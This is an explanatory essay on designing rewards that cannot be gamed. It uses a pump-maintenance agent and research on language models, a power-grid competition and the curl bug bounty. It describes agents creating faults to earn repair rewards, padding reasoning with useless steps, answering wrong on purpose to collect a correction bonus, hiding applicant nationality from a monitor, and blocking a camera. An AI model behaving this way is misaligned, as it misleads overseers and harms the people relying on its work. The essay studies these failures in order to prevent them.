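If the delay is always the same, the designer can enlarge the charge to compensate. At a discount factor of 0.9, a charge of about 164,500 in 20 shifts' time counts as much as 20,000 now. But if the enlarged charge arrives immediately, the agent's threshold falls to 0.6%, and the charge becomes another inflated penalty. A simpler solution in simulation, where the pump's true state is available, is to charge the agent as soon as it fails to call about a fault.

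Lee and colleagues suspect that discounting explains why their DQN agent did no maintenance. With a discount factor of 0.99, costs more than about 100 steps away count for little, and even the shortest-lived bearing lasted 515 steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent's input included each bearing's remaining life. One step before a failure, discounting only reduces the 5,000 penalty to 4,950. Servicing the bearing then costs 25, and all later running costs add up to about 100 after discounting, so the agent should have serviced it.

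Raising the discount factor to 0.999 changed almost nothing. Lee and colleagues call their explanation plausible but unproven, and list other possible causes, including how the agent explored during training. They suggest methods that minimise the average cost per step without discounting later costs, but they haven't tested them on the bearings.

### Temporary fixes

An agent can also earn reward for a good result that doesn't last. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested AI agents on repairing faults in running software systems. In 782 of the 1,948 failed attempts, the agent's change was working when the agent declared the repair finished, but stopped working after a restart or the next event that triggered the fault. Some of these agents may have believed that they had fixed the problem. If a designer rewarded the repair as soon as the agent declared it finished,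 training would reinforce temporary fixes either way.

Suppose the crew can top up the oil in a failing pump bearing for 200, which keeps the pump running for one more shift, or replace the bearing for 1,000. If the designer scores each shift separately, topping up is always cheaper. If later costs count too, the agent has to pay 200 every shift, which adds up to

200 / (1 − γ)

The total cost of repeated top-ups is more than 1,000 when the discount factor γ is above 0.8. At 0.9 it is 2,000, so the agent does better by replacing the bearing. At 0.7 it is 667, so the agent does better by continuing to add oil.

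A high discount factor doesn't help near the end of a training run, because costs that arise after the run don't reduce the agent's reward. With four shifts left, four top-ups cost at most 800, so the agent has no reason to replace the bearing. The designer can correct this by inspecting the simulated pump at the end of the run and charging the agent for any repair the pump still needs.

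## Removing the profit from creating a fault and repairing it

Subtracting reward for every repair gives the agent a reason not to break the pump. A designer may still want to reward repairs, because the agent then learns sooner that repairing faults is useful. Rewarding the agent only for faults that the crew confirms stops false reports, but it doesn't stop the agent from creating faults, because those faults are real when the crew arrives.

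Suppose the agent's only reward is 500 for each confirmed fault, and it can damage a bearing and call the crew within one shift. An honest agent with perfect detection earns 1,000 per 100 shifts, from the 2 faults that occur naturally. An agent that damages the pump in every shift earns 50,000, and the plant pays 100,000 for the visits, plus parts. The dishonest agent's inspection record also looks better, because the crew finds a fault on every visit, compared with only 27% of visits for an honest agent with 90% detection.

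The designer has to make the agent lose as much reward when the pump gets worse as it gains when the pump recovers, because more careful inspection wouldn't help.

### Paying for changes in condition

Potential-based shaping is a way of doing this that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) set out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a fixed score Φ(s), called its potential. When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

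F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let a healthy pump score 10 and a faulty one 0, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The table compares this payment with a plain bonus of 10 for each repair.

| Change in the pump | Potential-based payment | Plain repair bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy to healthy | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Healthy to faulty | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Faulty to healthy | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 10 |
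| Faulty to faulty | 0 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, breaking the pump and then repairing it earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while leaving it alone earns nothing. An agent that repeats this forever earns about 47.

With the potential-based reward, breaking the pump and then repairing it earns −10 + 0.9 × 9 = −1.9. Keeping it healthy for the same two steps earns −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The agent therefore gains nothing by breaking and repairing the pump, and once the ordinary reward includes a penalty for the crew's visit, doing so is worse than leaving the pump alone.

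A healthy pump receives −1 because a score of 10 at the next step is worth only 9 now. This looks like a penalty for good behaviour, but discounting affects both routes equally.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any run that passes through the states s_0, s_1, and so on up to s_N. The shaping payments, discounted in the usual way, add up to

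[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s_1), and the next one contributes −γΦ(s_1), so the two cancel. The same happens to the score of every state between the start and the end. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends remain:

shaping total = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

Over two steps, this is 0.81 × 10 − 10 = −1.9 for any route that starts and ends with a healthy pump.

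The agent can't influence Φ(s_0), because the starting state is set before it acts. If the other term is zero, shaping changes the total of every run from the same starting state by the same amount. Every policy's average total then shifts equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The shaped and ordinary rewards are therefore an unhackable pair by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

The proof only adds up rewards along a run, so it holds even if the agent can't see the pump's true condition or the scores are inaccurate. Suppose the designer computes Φ from a temperature sensor, and the agent cools the sensor to fake a recovery. The agent gains reward when the reading improves, but loses it when the reading worsens again or the run ends.

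### Conditions for the guarantee

The potential must be zero wherever a run stops. Otherwise, the agent can end up preferring a worse end state. Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two end states. One has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109, so the agent chooses the end state with no true reward. This happens at any discount factor above about 0.1.

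*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the rule also applies when the designer cuts a run off after a fixed number of steps. If the simulated pump still scores 10 at the cut-off, a repair in the last step earns 9 that no later step cancels. The designer should set the final score to zero, even though the same healthy pump scores 10 in the middle of a run. The designer should put the penalty for repairs still needed at the end of a run in the ordinary reward.

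If a run never ends, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero by itself, provided that γ is below 1 and the scores are bounded. Without discounting, the run has to end eventually whatever the agent does, as Klassen (2016) explains in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

The discount factor in the shaping formula must also match the one used in training. Suppose the designer computes the shaping rewards with 0.9 and later raises the training value to 0.99. Keeping the pump healthy for two steps then earns −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99, while breaking and repairing it earns −10 + 0.99 × 9 = −1.09. Each break and repair therefore earns the agent 0.9 more than keeping the pump healthy, unless penalties in the ordinary reward outweigh the difference. A designer could easily cause this by accident while tuning the discount factor.

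Shaping also doesn't fix a bad ordinary reward. If the ordinary reward still gives 500 for each confirmed fault, adding potential-based shaping doesn't make sabotage any less rewarding. The designer has to replace the 500 with the shaping reward.

Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments, so a designer has to know more about the environment to tell whether one is safe. A plain repair bonus may be safe if the agent can't cause faults or let them develop. The bicycle agent's bonus for getting closer to the goal wasn't safe, because the agent could always ride away and collect it again.

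### What shaping leaves to the ordinary reward

If shaping were the pump agent's only reward, the agent would have no reason to repair anything. If the pump stays healthy forever, the agent earns −1 at every step, which adds up to −10 after discounting. If the pump breaks immediately and stays broken, the agent earns −10 once and nothing afterwards, which is the same total. The reason to repair must therefore come from the ordinary reward, such as the 20,000 charge for a missed fault. For the same reason, shaping doesn't make the agent stay silent when the ordinary reward is sound.

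Shaping can change how quickly the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial estimates already include the potentials. Shaping is therefore a way to give the agent good initial estimates. Klassen notes that the ideal potential for a state is the highest total reward the agent could earn from there. If reward is measured in the plant's costs and a visit to fix a known fault costs 1,000, a faulty pump's potential should be about 1,000 below a healthy pump's.

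Even ideal scores don't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the ideal score for each square. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0.01, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

They suggest shifting all the scores by a constant to suit the learner's initial estimates. If we subtract 10 from both pump scores, a healthy pump scores 0 and a faulty one −10. A repair then earns 10, the same as the plain bonus, but breaking the pump earns −9. Breaking and then repairing it therefore earns −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as leaving it healthy. The agent also earns 1 for each step the pump stays faulty, which may mislead it early in training, although it doesn't change the best policy. The score at the end of a run must still be zero, so a shift can distort the last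 step and is riskier when runs are short.

### Language models that padded their answers

Designers of language models face a similar problem when they reward steps of reasoning. The model reaches its answer only at the end, so designers may train another model to score each step. If every score is positive, the model being trained can earn more reward by writing more steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. When they added step scores to the reward for a correct answer, the model began to fill its solutions with very short, useless steps. In one answer, the useful steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. The model then added steps that contained only an emoji or a word such as "ready" or "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole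 answer earned 146.42. A correct answer had a weight of 5, so about 39 useless steps at 0.13 each added as much reward as solving the problem.

They tested two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero:

payment for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.13 gets −0.37, so padding lowers the model's total reward.

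The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. Because the reward for a correct answer already covers the end, the last step receives nothing for its score, and the step before it receives its full score. The step rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow, because the later scores cancel.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
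| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers and step scores with both | 31.44% |

The 11.16% accuracy is from the first of five passes through the training data, and accuracy fell further after that. Clip and Delta together prevented the collapse, but accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than with a reward for correct answers alone. If a designer can check the final answer, step scores therefore add little and can greatly reduce accuracy if they go wrong. Gao and colleagues also examined a fixed penalty per step, using solutions they had padded themselves, and found that a padded solution could still earn more reward than a correct one.

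Delta differs slightly from potential-based shaping. In shaping, the score that remains after the differences cancel belongs to a starting state that the agent didn't choose, but in Delta it belongs to the first step the model writes. The model can therefore still gain up to 1, but only once, by opening with a step that scores well, such as a careful restatement of the question.

Clip has a different weakness. No step can earn more than zero, so a model can avoid every deduction by leaving out steps, including ones it needs. Only the reward for a correct answer discourages this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists both padding and solutions with too few or overly short steps among common forms of reward hacking.

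The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, a later method for writing programs that makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the code, so a model can't earn reward for good-looking reasoning that leads to a broken program. But making the reward depend on the result didn't prevent needless zooming in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, and by the same argument it wouldn't remove the gain from padding a solution that already works. The designer would also need to limit the total reward for steps.

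### A bonus for correcting a mistake

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model for improving its own answers. Their method, SCoRe, has the model answer a question, tells it that there might be an error, and asks it to answer again. In ordinary training, models tended to give their best answer first and then change little or nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a bonus for improvement. If r_1 and r_2 are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the two answers is

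total = r_1 + r_2 + α(r_2 − r_1)

leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The size of the bonus is α, which they say should be "ideally larger than 1.0".

| First answer | Second answer | Total | Total if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

When α is above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more reward than two right answers. A model that can already answer correctly on its first try could therefore earn more by first giving a wrong answer, which creates the need for a correction.

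The bonus resembles a potential-based payment in which a correct answer has a potential of α, but it leaves out the payment for the first answer. If the designer also paid αr_1 for that answer, two right answers would earn 2 + α, which is always more than a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn, so the model would have no reason to make deliberate mistakes. But the bonus and the extra payment would add up to αr_2, which only gives more weight to the final answer. They would no longer serve the bonus's purpose of favouring a model that corrects itself over one that is right from the start.

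When Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus, they are concerned about a model that never corrects itself, and they don't raise the possibility that a model might give wrong first answers deliberately. Before adding the bonus, they ran a training stage that rewarded only the second answer and strongly penalised changes to the model's usual first answers. In the main stage, a correct first answer also earned reward, and the model was still penalised for drifting from the original model.

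The results show no sign of deliberate mistakes on mathematics problems. Training with the bonus raised accuracy on the first answer from 52.6% to 60.0%, and on the second from 41.4% to 64.4%. Training without the bonus produced accuracies of 60.0% and 62.6%, so the bonus improved the second answer by 1.8 points without making the first worse. On a programming test, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a change too small to show anything.

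The trained model's low success rate at correcting mistakes may explain why it didn't learn to make them deliberately. It corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers to the mathematics problems and changed about 2% of its right ones to wrong ones. At α = 2, a wrong first answer would then earn 0.145 × 3, or about 0.44 on average, and a right one about 1.93. A deliberate mistake would increase the reward only if the model could correct it at least 64% of the time. But a model that knew the answer and hid it could do so almost every time, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus would be safe with a more capable model or longer training.

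### When nobody can score the state

Potential-based shaping needs a score for every state, and for many tasks nobody can specify those scores. It also leaves the task's ordinary reward unchanged, so it can't help if sabotage lets the agent earn more of that reward later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) suggest training the agent to ignore later rewards, a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). At each step, training increases only the sum of the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, as if the discount factor were zero. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in the future. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

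In the pump example, the agent would then earn nothing from the later repair if it ran the motor too hard. It has no reason to do so as long as the overseer doesn't approve of the action, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as sabotage.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. The model could score well by passing its own tests. Another model judged whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high even though its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were better. This held across ten training runs for each method. To leave room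 for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so the starting point was artificial.

In the second experiment, a model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then made a decision based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet the model made better decisions than it could have made without knowing the nationality. With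 MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without that information, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its performance.

The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results hardly changed. The monitor's approval therefore contributed little in this experiment. The improvement came from cutting the link between the summary and the reward for the later decision.

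The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look several steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, collecting the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, and looking further ahead made it more likely to block the camera.

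The overseer also has to judge an action before seeing its consequences. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because doing so improved the copy's decision. At the pump, sabotage would likewise be rewarded again if the overseer waited until the end of the shift and approved whatever had led to a successful repair.

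### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA can only learn long-term plans that the overseer already expects to work. Farquhar and colleagues say it would probably never have learned a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. They also say that such an agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. In 2025 they advised developers not to use the method on the systems of the time, and to improve monitoring first.

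The main drawback of using MONA in a plant would be that the agent might not call for a repair when one is needed. Suppose the agent sees an alarm that means a 27% chance of a fault, and a missed fault would cause a breakdown several steps later. Training ignores that later loss, so the overseer's approval has to account for it. A call avoids an average loss of 5,400 and costs 1,000. If the overseer underestimates the danger and values the call at less than 1,000, the agent won't make it, and training won't correct the mistake when breakdowns follow. The designer can compare past approvals with what happened afterwards, but can't feed the outcome of each action back into its reward without losing MONA's protection.

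MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and returned the stored answers. If the pump agent can damage a bearing and order its repair in one step, the designer has to divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA does not stop false reports either, unless the overseer's disapproval lowers the agent's reward by more than a call raises it.

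## Verifying, charging for and rationing alarms

A designer who wants to keep rewarding an agent for raising alarms can use inspections to find false alarms and penalize the agent for them. The designer could instead reward the agent for stating probabilities accurately, or limit how many alarms it can raise.

### Fines after inspection

Suppose the agent earns a bonus b for each call and the reward includes no other payments or charges except a fine f, which the agent pays if an inspection exposes a needless call. Let q be the probability that a needless call is exposed. It is below 1 if inspectors check only some of the calls, or if they sometimes fail to recognise a sound pump. With a fault probability of p, a call earns b for certain and leads to the fine with probability (1 − p)q. Calling pays when b is greater than (1 − p)qf, which means when

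p > 1 − b / (qf)

With a bonus of 500 and q at 0.5, a fine of about 1,053 sets the agent's threshold at 5%, the same as the plant's. A call to a sound pump then earns the agent 500 and loses it about 526 in fines on average.

That margin is thin, because if q falls below about 0.475, the average fine drops below the bonus and the agent does best by calling every shift. Better inspection also causes trouble if the designer leaves the fine unchanged. If q rises to 0.7, the agent's threshold rises to 32%, above the 27% chance of a fault after an alarm from the 90% detector. The agent then never calls, and the plant pays 40,000 per 100 shifts instead of 10,700.

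The fine needs much less precision if the reward also charges the agent the plant's true costs, 1,000 for each call and 20,000 for each missed fault. Calling then pays when

p > (1,000 − b + qf) / (20,000 + qf)

The table compares the two rewards, with the bonus at 500 and the fine at 1,053 throughout.

| Chance of exposing a needless call (q) | Threshold with bonus and fine only | Threshold with true costs as well |
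|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None (always call) | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 6.9% |

In the middle column, the threshold depends on a small difference between the bonus and the average fine, so a small error in q changes it a lot. In the last column, the charge for a missed fault is so large that the same error barely changes the threshold. A designer who can charge the true costs could drop both the bonus and the fine, but may want to keep the bonus so that the agent learns to call at all.

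The agent's average earnings depend only on the product qf, so the designer could save money on inspections by exposing one needless call in 20 instead of half of them and raising the fine to 10,526. The agent would then make about 20 needless calls for every fine, so it would need more training to learn that such calls are unprofitable.

Inspectors can also miss an intermittent fault, as workshops do with some aircraft parts, and so fine an honest call. Suppose they miss half of the intermittent faults that the agent correctly reports. If the bonus and the fine are the only incentives, each such report loses the agent about 526 on average and earns it 500, so the agent does better by staying silent even when it is certain of the fault. Fines for needless calls also don't deter the agent from creating a real need for a call.

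### People who diagnose what they are paid to treat

A mechanic or a dentist often decides what a customer needs and then sells it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) review research on such services, which economists call credence goods. The main problems studied include overtreatment, which corresponds to needless repairs, and undertreatment, which corresponds to silence.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2020), a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 28% of them recommended treatment. Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to do so. Dentists with free appointments have more to gain from an extra filling, which would explain the pattern, but waits may also be shorter because patients avoid dentists who diagnose badly.

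*Auto Repair and Maintenance* (Ephraim, Kahane and LaHelst, 1978) summarises studies from eight US states in which researchers took 200 cars with known faults to repair shops. Forty percent of the shops charged for unnecessary repairs, and 10% charged for work they hadn't done.

Ephraim and colleagues estimated that American drivers spent $8.5 billion a year on unneeded work. They attributed $2 billion of this to possible fraud, $3 billion to package deals that included unneeded parts, $2 billion to servicing that was too frequent and $1.5 billion to poor diagnosis. A fine for proven lies would therefore not prevent most of that spending.

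One remedy is to have one person diagnose the fault and another repair it. Bester and Dahm (2014) show in a theoretical model that customers can then always get the best possible outcome. The US government tried this in the 1970s. *Repair Industry Response to Diagnostic Inspection Projects* (Cook, 1978) describes five projects that carried out 92,819 inspections separately from any repair, plus 32,734 reinspections after repairs.

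Separation did not end needless repairs. Ephraim and colleagues report that in the Alabama project, 30% of the repairs drivers bought were unnecessary according to the inspection. This is lower than the earlier 40%, but that figure was a share of shops rather than repairs, so the difference doesn't show that separation helped. Across the projects, nearly 30% of the cars that failed their first inspection failed again at reinspection, so drivers were also paying for repairs that didn't work. GAO's 1980 report to the US Senate, *Public and Private Coordination Needed*, concluded that such diagnostic centres had potential but lacked state funding.

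Drivers in these projects still had to take the inspection report to a shop that earned more by doing more work. Experiments with computer repairs suggest that an informed customer doesn't change that incentive much. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues found that telling a repairer about another expert's opinion didn't increase the rate of successful repairs or lower the average price. In *Credence Goods Markets and the Informational Value of New Media*, a 2019 field experiment, even customers who had correctly diagnosed the problem paid no less.

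In the pump example, separation would mean that one agent estimates the probability of a fault and gets no reward for calls, while the owner or a second agent decides whether to send the crew. Adding a monitor that gives a second opinion, without changing the first agent's reward per call, would be closer to the computer-repair experiments. The monitor's opinion affects the first agent's training only if it changes that agent's reward, for instance by raising q.

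### A bounty for software flaws

curl is free software for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations according to *The pressure*, by its lead developer, Stenberg (2026). From April 2019 until 31 January 2026, the curl project offered anyone a reward, known as a bug bounty, for correctly reporting a security flaw in the software. People who sent wrong reports lost almost nothing.

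The curl bug bounty worked well for most of that time. In its first five and a half years, the project received 477 reports, of which 73 (15.4%) described real vulnerabilities and another 92 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, and earlier posts). The average reward was about $1,220. By the end, people had reported 87 vulnerabilities and earned more than $100,000.

In 2025, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By the middle of that year, about 20% of submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop, plausible-looking reports that a language model had made up. He suspected that AI had also misled the people who sent many of the others. Three or four members of the security team spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report. At the low end, that comes to 30 hours of work per real vulnerability if one report in 20 is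 real, up from about 10 hours at the earlier rate.

A report with a 5% chance of being right was worth about $61 at the average reward, which is a good return on a few minutes with a chatbot. A refundable deposit, which the reporter loses if the report is wrong, would work like charging a code critic for invented bugs. By the same formula, a $64 deposit would make a report worth submitting only if it had more than a 5% chance of being right. People suggested such a fee, but Stenberg rejected it because international payments and refunds would create work and the fee would keep away some people who had found real flaws. A deposit also deters only people who know their report is weak, and Stenberg thought many reporters sincerely believed they were helping.

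The project did have a mild penalty, because HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers a user's reputation score after an invalid one. Stenberg found that this hardly worried new users, who could open another account. A penalty can't take away more than the reporter has to lose, and an agent whose record resets at the start of each training run also has little to lose if its only punishment is lower trust later.

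The curl project therefore stopped paying bounties. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's notice, which says that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The table shows what happened to the reports.

| Period | Reward | Share of reports that were real vulnerabilities | Number of reports |
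|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 15.4% | 477 in total |
| 2025 | Yes | Below 5% | More than double the earlier rate |
| From March 2026 | No | About 15–16% | About double the 2025 rate |

Removing the payment may not fully explain the improvement in the last row, because other things changed as well. Reports fell sharply in February 2026, when the project had also moved to a different website, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, thought the move might explain part of the fall. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. A few weeks later, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that AI slop was no longer a problem, although there were more reports than ever. The 15–16% figure comes from daily.dev's summary of that post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*.

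When someone asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI tools may therefore have raised the share of real reports whether or not curl was paying. Payment doesn't fully explain the flood of bad reports either, because HackerOne's figures showed no comparable increase for Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties.

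Good reports continued without the money. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), the next release of curl, due on 14 October 2026, fixes 22 vulnerabilities, one of which the project rates as high severity. People who report flaws may care about their reputation or the software. A trained agent has no such motive unless its training supplied one, so a designer who removes the bonus for raising an alarm has to give the agent another reason to raise one, such as a penalty for missed faults.

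### Paying for accurate probabilities

A designer can also reward the agent for accurate estimates instead of for calls. The agent reports the probability of a fault, and the owner sends the crew if the probability is above 5%. The agent then gains nothing from a visit, and the owner can move the threshold without retraining the agent if the costs change.

The reward has to make the honest estimate the best report. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does this with a squared error. If the agent reports r, its loss is

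(r − y)^2

where y is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't. If the agent believes that the probability of a fault is p, its average loss is

p(1 − r)^2 + (1 − p)r^2 = (r − p)^2 + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term before it is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting what it believes.

Squaring the error is essential. The next table compares the Brier score with a loss equal to the unsquared difference between r and y, for an agent that believes there is a 27% chance of a fault.

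| Report | Average loss, squared difference | Average loss, plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 27% | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

With the plain difference, the agent does best by reporting 0% whenever it thinks the probability of a fault is below 50%. The owner would never hear about most of the faults that justify a visit.

Even the Brier score can encourage silence if the designer applies it only after a visit. When the detector raises an alarm, an honest report of 27% brings the crew and an average loss of 0.20, while a false report of 4% avoids the loss because no crew comes. The designer has to score shifts without a visit as well, including those that end in a breakdown.

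Inspection errors also affect the reports. If the crew misses 10% of faults and the designer scores the agent against the crew's findings, an agent that puts the probability of a fault at p gets its best expected score by reporting 0.9p. An owner who knows this can lower the threshold for a visit from 5% to 4.5%.

The score is also a weak guide to an agent's value to the plant when faults are rare. Over 100 shifts, an agent that always reports 0% has an average total loss of 2.0, while an agent that uses the 90% detector and reports honestly has an average total loss of about 1.5. These totals are fairly close, but the second agent is worth 29,300 more to the plant, so a designer shouldn't assume that an agent with a good average score is useful.

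### Making the forecast come true

The proof that honesty is best assumes that the agent can't influence the pump. An honest agent's expected loss, p(1 − p), comes from uncertainty, and an agent with access to the controls can remove it. An agent that sees a 50% chance of a fault and reports 50% expects to lose 0.25. If it breaks the pump and reports 100%, it loses nothing. The forecast is accurate and the fault is real, so neither the score nor an inspection reveals the sabotage.

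This is a created need, although nobody is paying for repairs. To prevent it, the designer can add a charge for every fault that occurs, whether or not the agent predicted it. Suppose the designer multiplies the Brier score by S and charges c for each fault. An honest agent then loses Sp(1 − p) + pc on average, and an agent that breaks the pump and says so loses c. Breaking the pump pays only when

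c < Sp

Since p can't exceed 1, a charge at least as large as S removes the incentive.

The charge must apply to every fault, even one the crew repairs in time. Suppose the designer charges only for breakdowns, sets c equal to S, and the agent sees a 3% chance of a fault. An honest report brings no crew, so the agent expects to lose 0.03S. If it reports 5.1%, the crew comes and the agent avoids that loss, while its Brier loss rises by only about 0.0004S, so it again has a reason to ask for needless visits. A charge for every fault doesn't create this incentive, because the report can't change whether there is already a fault.

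### An attention budget for a power grid

Another approach is to limit the number of alarms. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which agents controlled a simulated power grid and could warn a human operator when they expected to fail. The grid had 36 substations, according to the 2025 survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*. The organisers tested the agents on 24 week-long scenarios, divided into five-minute steps. An opponent program disconnected a power line about once a day.

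No human operator took part. The organisers represented the operator's attention by a budget with three rules:

- each alarm costs 1, and the agent can't raise one if it has less than 1 left
- the budget recovers by 1.5 a day while the agent raises no alarms
- the budget can't exceed 3

An agent could therefore raise three alarms in a row, but only about 1.5 a day over a longer period. After using up its budget, it had to wait 16 hours for the next alarm.

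The timing of an alarm mattered too. The ideal was 35 minutes before a blackout, which would give an operator time to study the problem. Alarms less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead didn't count. Each scenario received an alarm score:

| Outcome | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout after a valid alarm | Up to 100, depending on timing and location |
| Blackout without a valid alarm | −200 |

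The agent also had to say which of three areas was in danger, and naming the wrong one reduced the score by a third. The published results fit the formula

score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − t) / 25)^2) × area

where t is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout, and area is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. (Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but their table of scores only makes sense with it.) An alarm 45 minutes ahead that names the wrong area, for example, scores 56. The alarm score counted for 30% of the final result, and the cost of running the grid for the other 70%.

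The two best agents each avoided a blackout in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before 5 of its 8 blackouts, and the runner-up before 4 of 8. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area. The winner raised 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78, so both stayed well within the long-run limit. But 10% of the time the runner-up had too little budget left to raise an alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

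Most of the alarms did not come before a blackout. The winner kept the grid running for about 132 simulated days and raised 0.63 alarms a day, or about 83 in total. Some of the alarms that weren't followed by a blackout may have been reasonable, because the grid was in danger and the agent then saved it. The competition couldn't distinguish these from needless alarms, and deducted 1 from the budget for each alarm of either kind.

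### Why an agent shouldn't cause a blackout to match its alarm

An agent that has raised an alarm might deliberately time a grid failure to make the alarm correct. The organisers removed the obvious incentive by giving an alarm score of 100 for avoiding a blackout, the same as for a perfectly timed alarm before one. If the agent can keep the grid running, a deliberate blackout can't improve its alarm score and lowers its score for running the grid. Marot and colleagues looked at the failures of the two best agents and saw no sign that either had failed on purpose.

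The incentive is not completely gone, though, if the agent isn't sure that it can last the week. Let u be the probability of a later blackout without a valid alarm. By carrying on, the agent can expect an alarm score of

100(1 − u) − 200u = 100 − 300u

If u is 20%, this is 40. A blackout 35 minutes after an alarm for the right area would score 100. The alarm score has a weight of 30%, so the extra 60 points would add 18 to the final result. Only the other 70% of the result, which is for running the grid, then discourages the agent from causing a blackout. A designer could reduce the risk by giving at most 50 for a blackout with a valid alarm. A deliberate blackout would then raise the alarm score only if u were above one in six.

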